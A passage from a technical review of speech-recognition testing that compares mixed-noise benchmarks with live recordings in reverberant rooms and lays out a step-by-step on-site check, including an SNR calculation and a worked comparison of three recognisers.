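The recognisers' word error rates were within 1.6 points of each other on close speech but almost 29 points apart in the noisiest distant condition. The mean rate rose by a further one to three points when the simulated speaker walked around.

These WERs are far higher than those from noise tests without room acoustics. Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 had a WER of 4.8% on LibriSpeech at 0 dB. The two tests used different noises and sentences, and 13 of the 15 speakers in the distant test were not native speakers of English. But their speech gave a mean WER of only 4.4% close up, so accents can't explain most of the difference. A recogniser with a low WER in added noise at 0 dB may still have a high WER for a speaker across the room at 5 dB.

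Goswami's experiment with Whisper Small in *RIR-Mega-Speech* supports the same conclusion. Simulated reverberation raised the WER on LibriSpeech from 5.2% to 7.7%. The reverberant WER was about 6% in rooms where sound took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to fade by 60 dB, and about 10% where it took 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. On a subset of the reverberant speech with a WER of 8.0%, adding white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 15 dB raised the WER to 31%.

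The rise of 23 points suggests that noise does more damage when reverberation has already blurred the speech. In Shah and colleagues' benchmark, white noise without reverberation raised the same model's WER by an average of 5.4 points over four levels. But Goswami did not test the noise without the reverberation, so the study doesn't show how much of the rise the noise would have caused alone.

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026), a companion study, reports that reverberation raised the WER of five Whisper models by 2.3 to 15.5 points, with the smallest rise for Large-v3. But the study has a scoring problem. Its WERs on clean LibriSpeech are between 29% and 55%, although these models normally score below 10%, and its character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words, are only 2% to 4%.

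The test had 1,600 utterances, so each one makes up 0.0625% of the total. All ten published WERs correspond to a whole number of utterances, so the scoring program probably counted each utterance as entirely right or entirely wrong. If so, the figures are the percentage of utterances with at least one mistake, and the rise for Large-v3 means that a further 2.3% of the utterances contained a mistake.

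The character error rates are more believable. Reverberation raised them from 3.7% to 7.5% for Whisper Tiny, from 1.9% to 2.4% for Medium and from 3.1% to 4.5% for Large-v3. Medium's rate rose the least, which contradicts the paper's claim that larger models are always more robust. In places, the paper also calls the room responses real, although they come from a simulated collection.

### Whether robustness to noise carries over to other damage

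*EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that learning to cope with added noise does not make a system more robust in general, so the results of a noise test may not carry over to phones and rooms. The study trained models that answer questions about audio clips, using ten types of noise at SNRs from −10 to 30 dB. Each model learned to give the same answers for noisy clips as a frozen copy of itself gave for the clean versions.

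The training raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Omni at −10 dB from 59.3% to 62.9%. With types of noise left out of the training, accuracy at −10 dB rose by 2.0 points. The researchers also tested 15 other kinds of damage, including reverberation, clipping, filtering and the compression that phones and streaming services use. Average accuracy fell by 0.5 points, with drops in 10 of the 15 conditions.

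A half-point change may not be a real difference, so the training probably did little harm, but it reliably helped only with added noise. The study measured correct answers, and a model can answer a question without recognising every word, so the result may not carry over exactly to WER.

Robustness to random noise also does not imply robustness to noise designed to mislead a recogniser. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that Whisper Large had a WER of 34.1% with specially calculated noise at 40 dB, about as high as with white noise 10,000 times as strong.

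### The case for added noise

Supporters of mixed tests can reply that live recordings also have serious weaknesses. Each new place or noise level requires another trip with speakers and equipment, while a computer can mix thousands of sentences at a new SNR in minutes. A mixed test can also be repeated exactly, and it shows what caused the extra errors.

Live recordings rarely allow such a clear conclusion. In CHiME-3, the correlation between the estimated SNR of a live test utterance and its WER, averaged over all the challenge systems, was only −0.23, so SNR explained about 5% of the variation in WER between utterances. The speaker, sentence, microphone and type of noise all varied, and the SNR estimates were uncertain, so a curve of WER against SNR drawn from those recordings would have been very hard to interpret.

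Mixing also lets researchers study one factor of a real room at a time. Saini and colleagues could estimate the effect of a moving speaker because they used the same voices, rooms and noises for the still and moving versions. With live speakers, they would have needed people to repeat each sentence identically while walking.

This is a good reason to use mixed speech to find out why a recogniser fails, but it does little to justify quoting a mixed WER as the error rate users will get. The CHiME-3 results support using mixed speech to drop clearly weaker recognisers from a list. Someone who needs the error rate for users can check the mixed test against a small set of recordings from the place where the recogniser will be used.

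### Checking a mixed test on site

The check follows the design of CHiME-3 on a smaller scale.

1. Choose a typical place, and put the phone or other device where users will have it.
2. Ask at least ten people to read 20 to 30 new sentences each, and record a few seconds of background before and after every sentence.
3. Estimate the SNR of each recording.
4. Record the same people reading the same sentences in a quiet room, close to the microphone.
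5. Add background noise from the site to the quiet recordings, at the SNR estimated for each live sentence.
6. Run every recogniser on both sets with the same settings, and score the transcripts with the same normaliser.
7. Compare the WERs and the order of the recognisers.

If users will be holding conversations, the tester should also record and transcribe some real ones.

Measuring the noise with a sound level meter is not enough to estimate the SNR, which also depends on the level of the speech. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (Naeem, Ruma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its voice assistant had a WER of 4.1% in a quiet room, 6.8% in office noise at 50 dB and 14.2% in a public place at 70 dB. These decibel figures are sound levels, not SNRs. In 70 dB noise, a voice that reaches the microphone at 75 dB gives an SNR of 5 dB, but a voice at 65 dB gives −5 dB. Without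 the speech levels, the results can't be placed on a curve of WER against SNR.

The background recorded around each sentence solves this problem, because subtracting its power from the total leaves the speech power:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ ((P_total − P_noise) / P_noise)

If the power is 0.0050 during the sentence and the background power before and after it is 0.0012, the speech has a power of 0.0038 and the SNR is 5.0 dB. This assumes that the noise stayed the same while the person was speaking. If the noise actually rose to 0.0018 during the sentence, the true SNR was only 2.5 dB. Averaging over many sentences reduces such errors, and the tester can discard sentences where the background changed a lot. The tester should measure the powers only while the person is speaking, or include the pauses in both the live and the mixed versions.

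Noise suppression on the phone would spoil the SNR estimate by making the pauses too quiet. Turning it off would make the test less realistic if users will have it on. Testers can instead measure the SNR from a second recorder beside the phone, with all processing turned off, and give the recogniser the phone's audio.

The precision of an average WER depends more on the number of speakers than on the number of sentences. If WER has a standard deviation of 8 points across speakers, the average for ten speakers has a standard error of about 2.5 points, however many sentences each one reads. For four speakers, as in the CHiME-3 test set, the standard error is 4 points.

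**Reading the comparison.** Suppose that three recognisers get these WERs:

| Recogniser | Mixed | Live on site |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9% | 15% |
| Y | 12% | 14% |
| Z | 20% | 27% |

The mixed test underestimated all three WERs by between two and seven points, so no single correction would fit them. It correctly ranked Z worst, but the live recordings may not be enough to check its ranking of X and Y. They aren't enough if, for example, a bootstrap that draws whole speakers gives an interval from −2 to 4 points for X's live WER minus Y's. In that case, the tester can rule out Z and then either record more speakers or choose between X and Y on cost or speed.

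If WER on the mixed and live speech differs by more than chance would explain, the tester can make the mixed speech more realistic one step at a time. Applying an impulse response measured on site adds the room's acoustics. Asking people to read in quiet while they hear the pub noise through headphones produces Lombard speech without noise in the recording. Playing the mixed speech to the phone through a good loudspeaker in a quiet room adds the phone's processing. If one of these steps brings the mixed WER close to the live WER, the original test probably left out the effect that step adds, and the tester can include it in later tests without going back to the pub.
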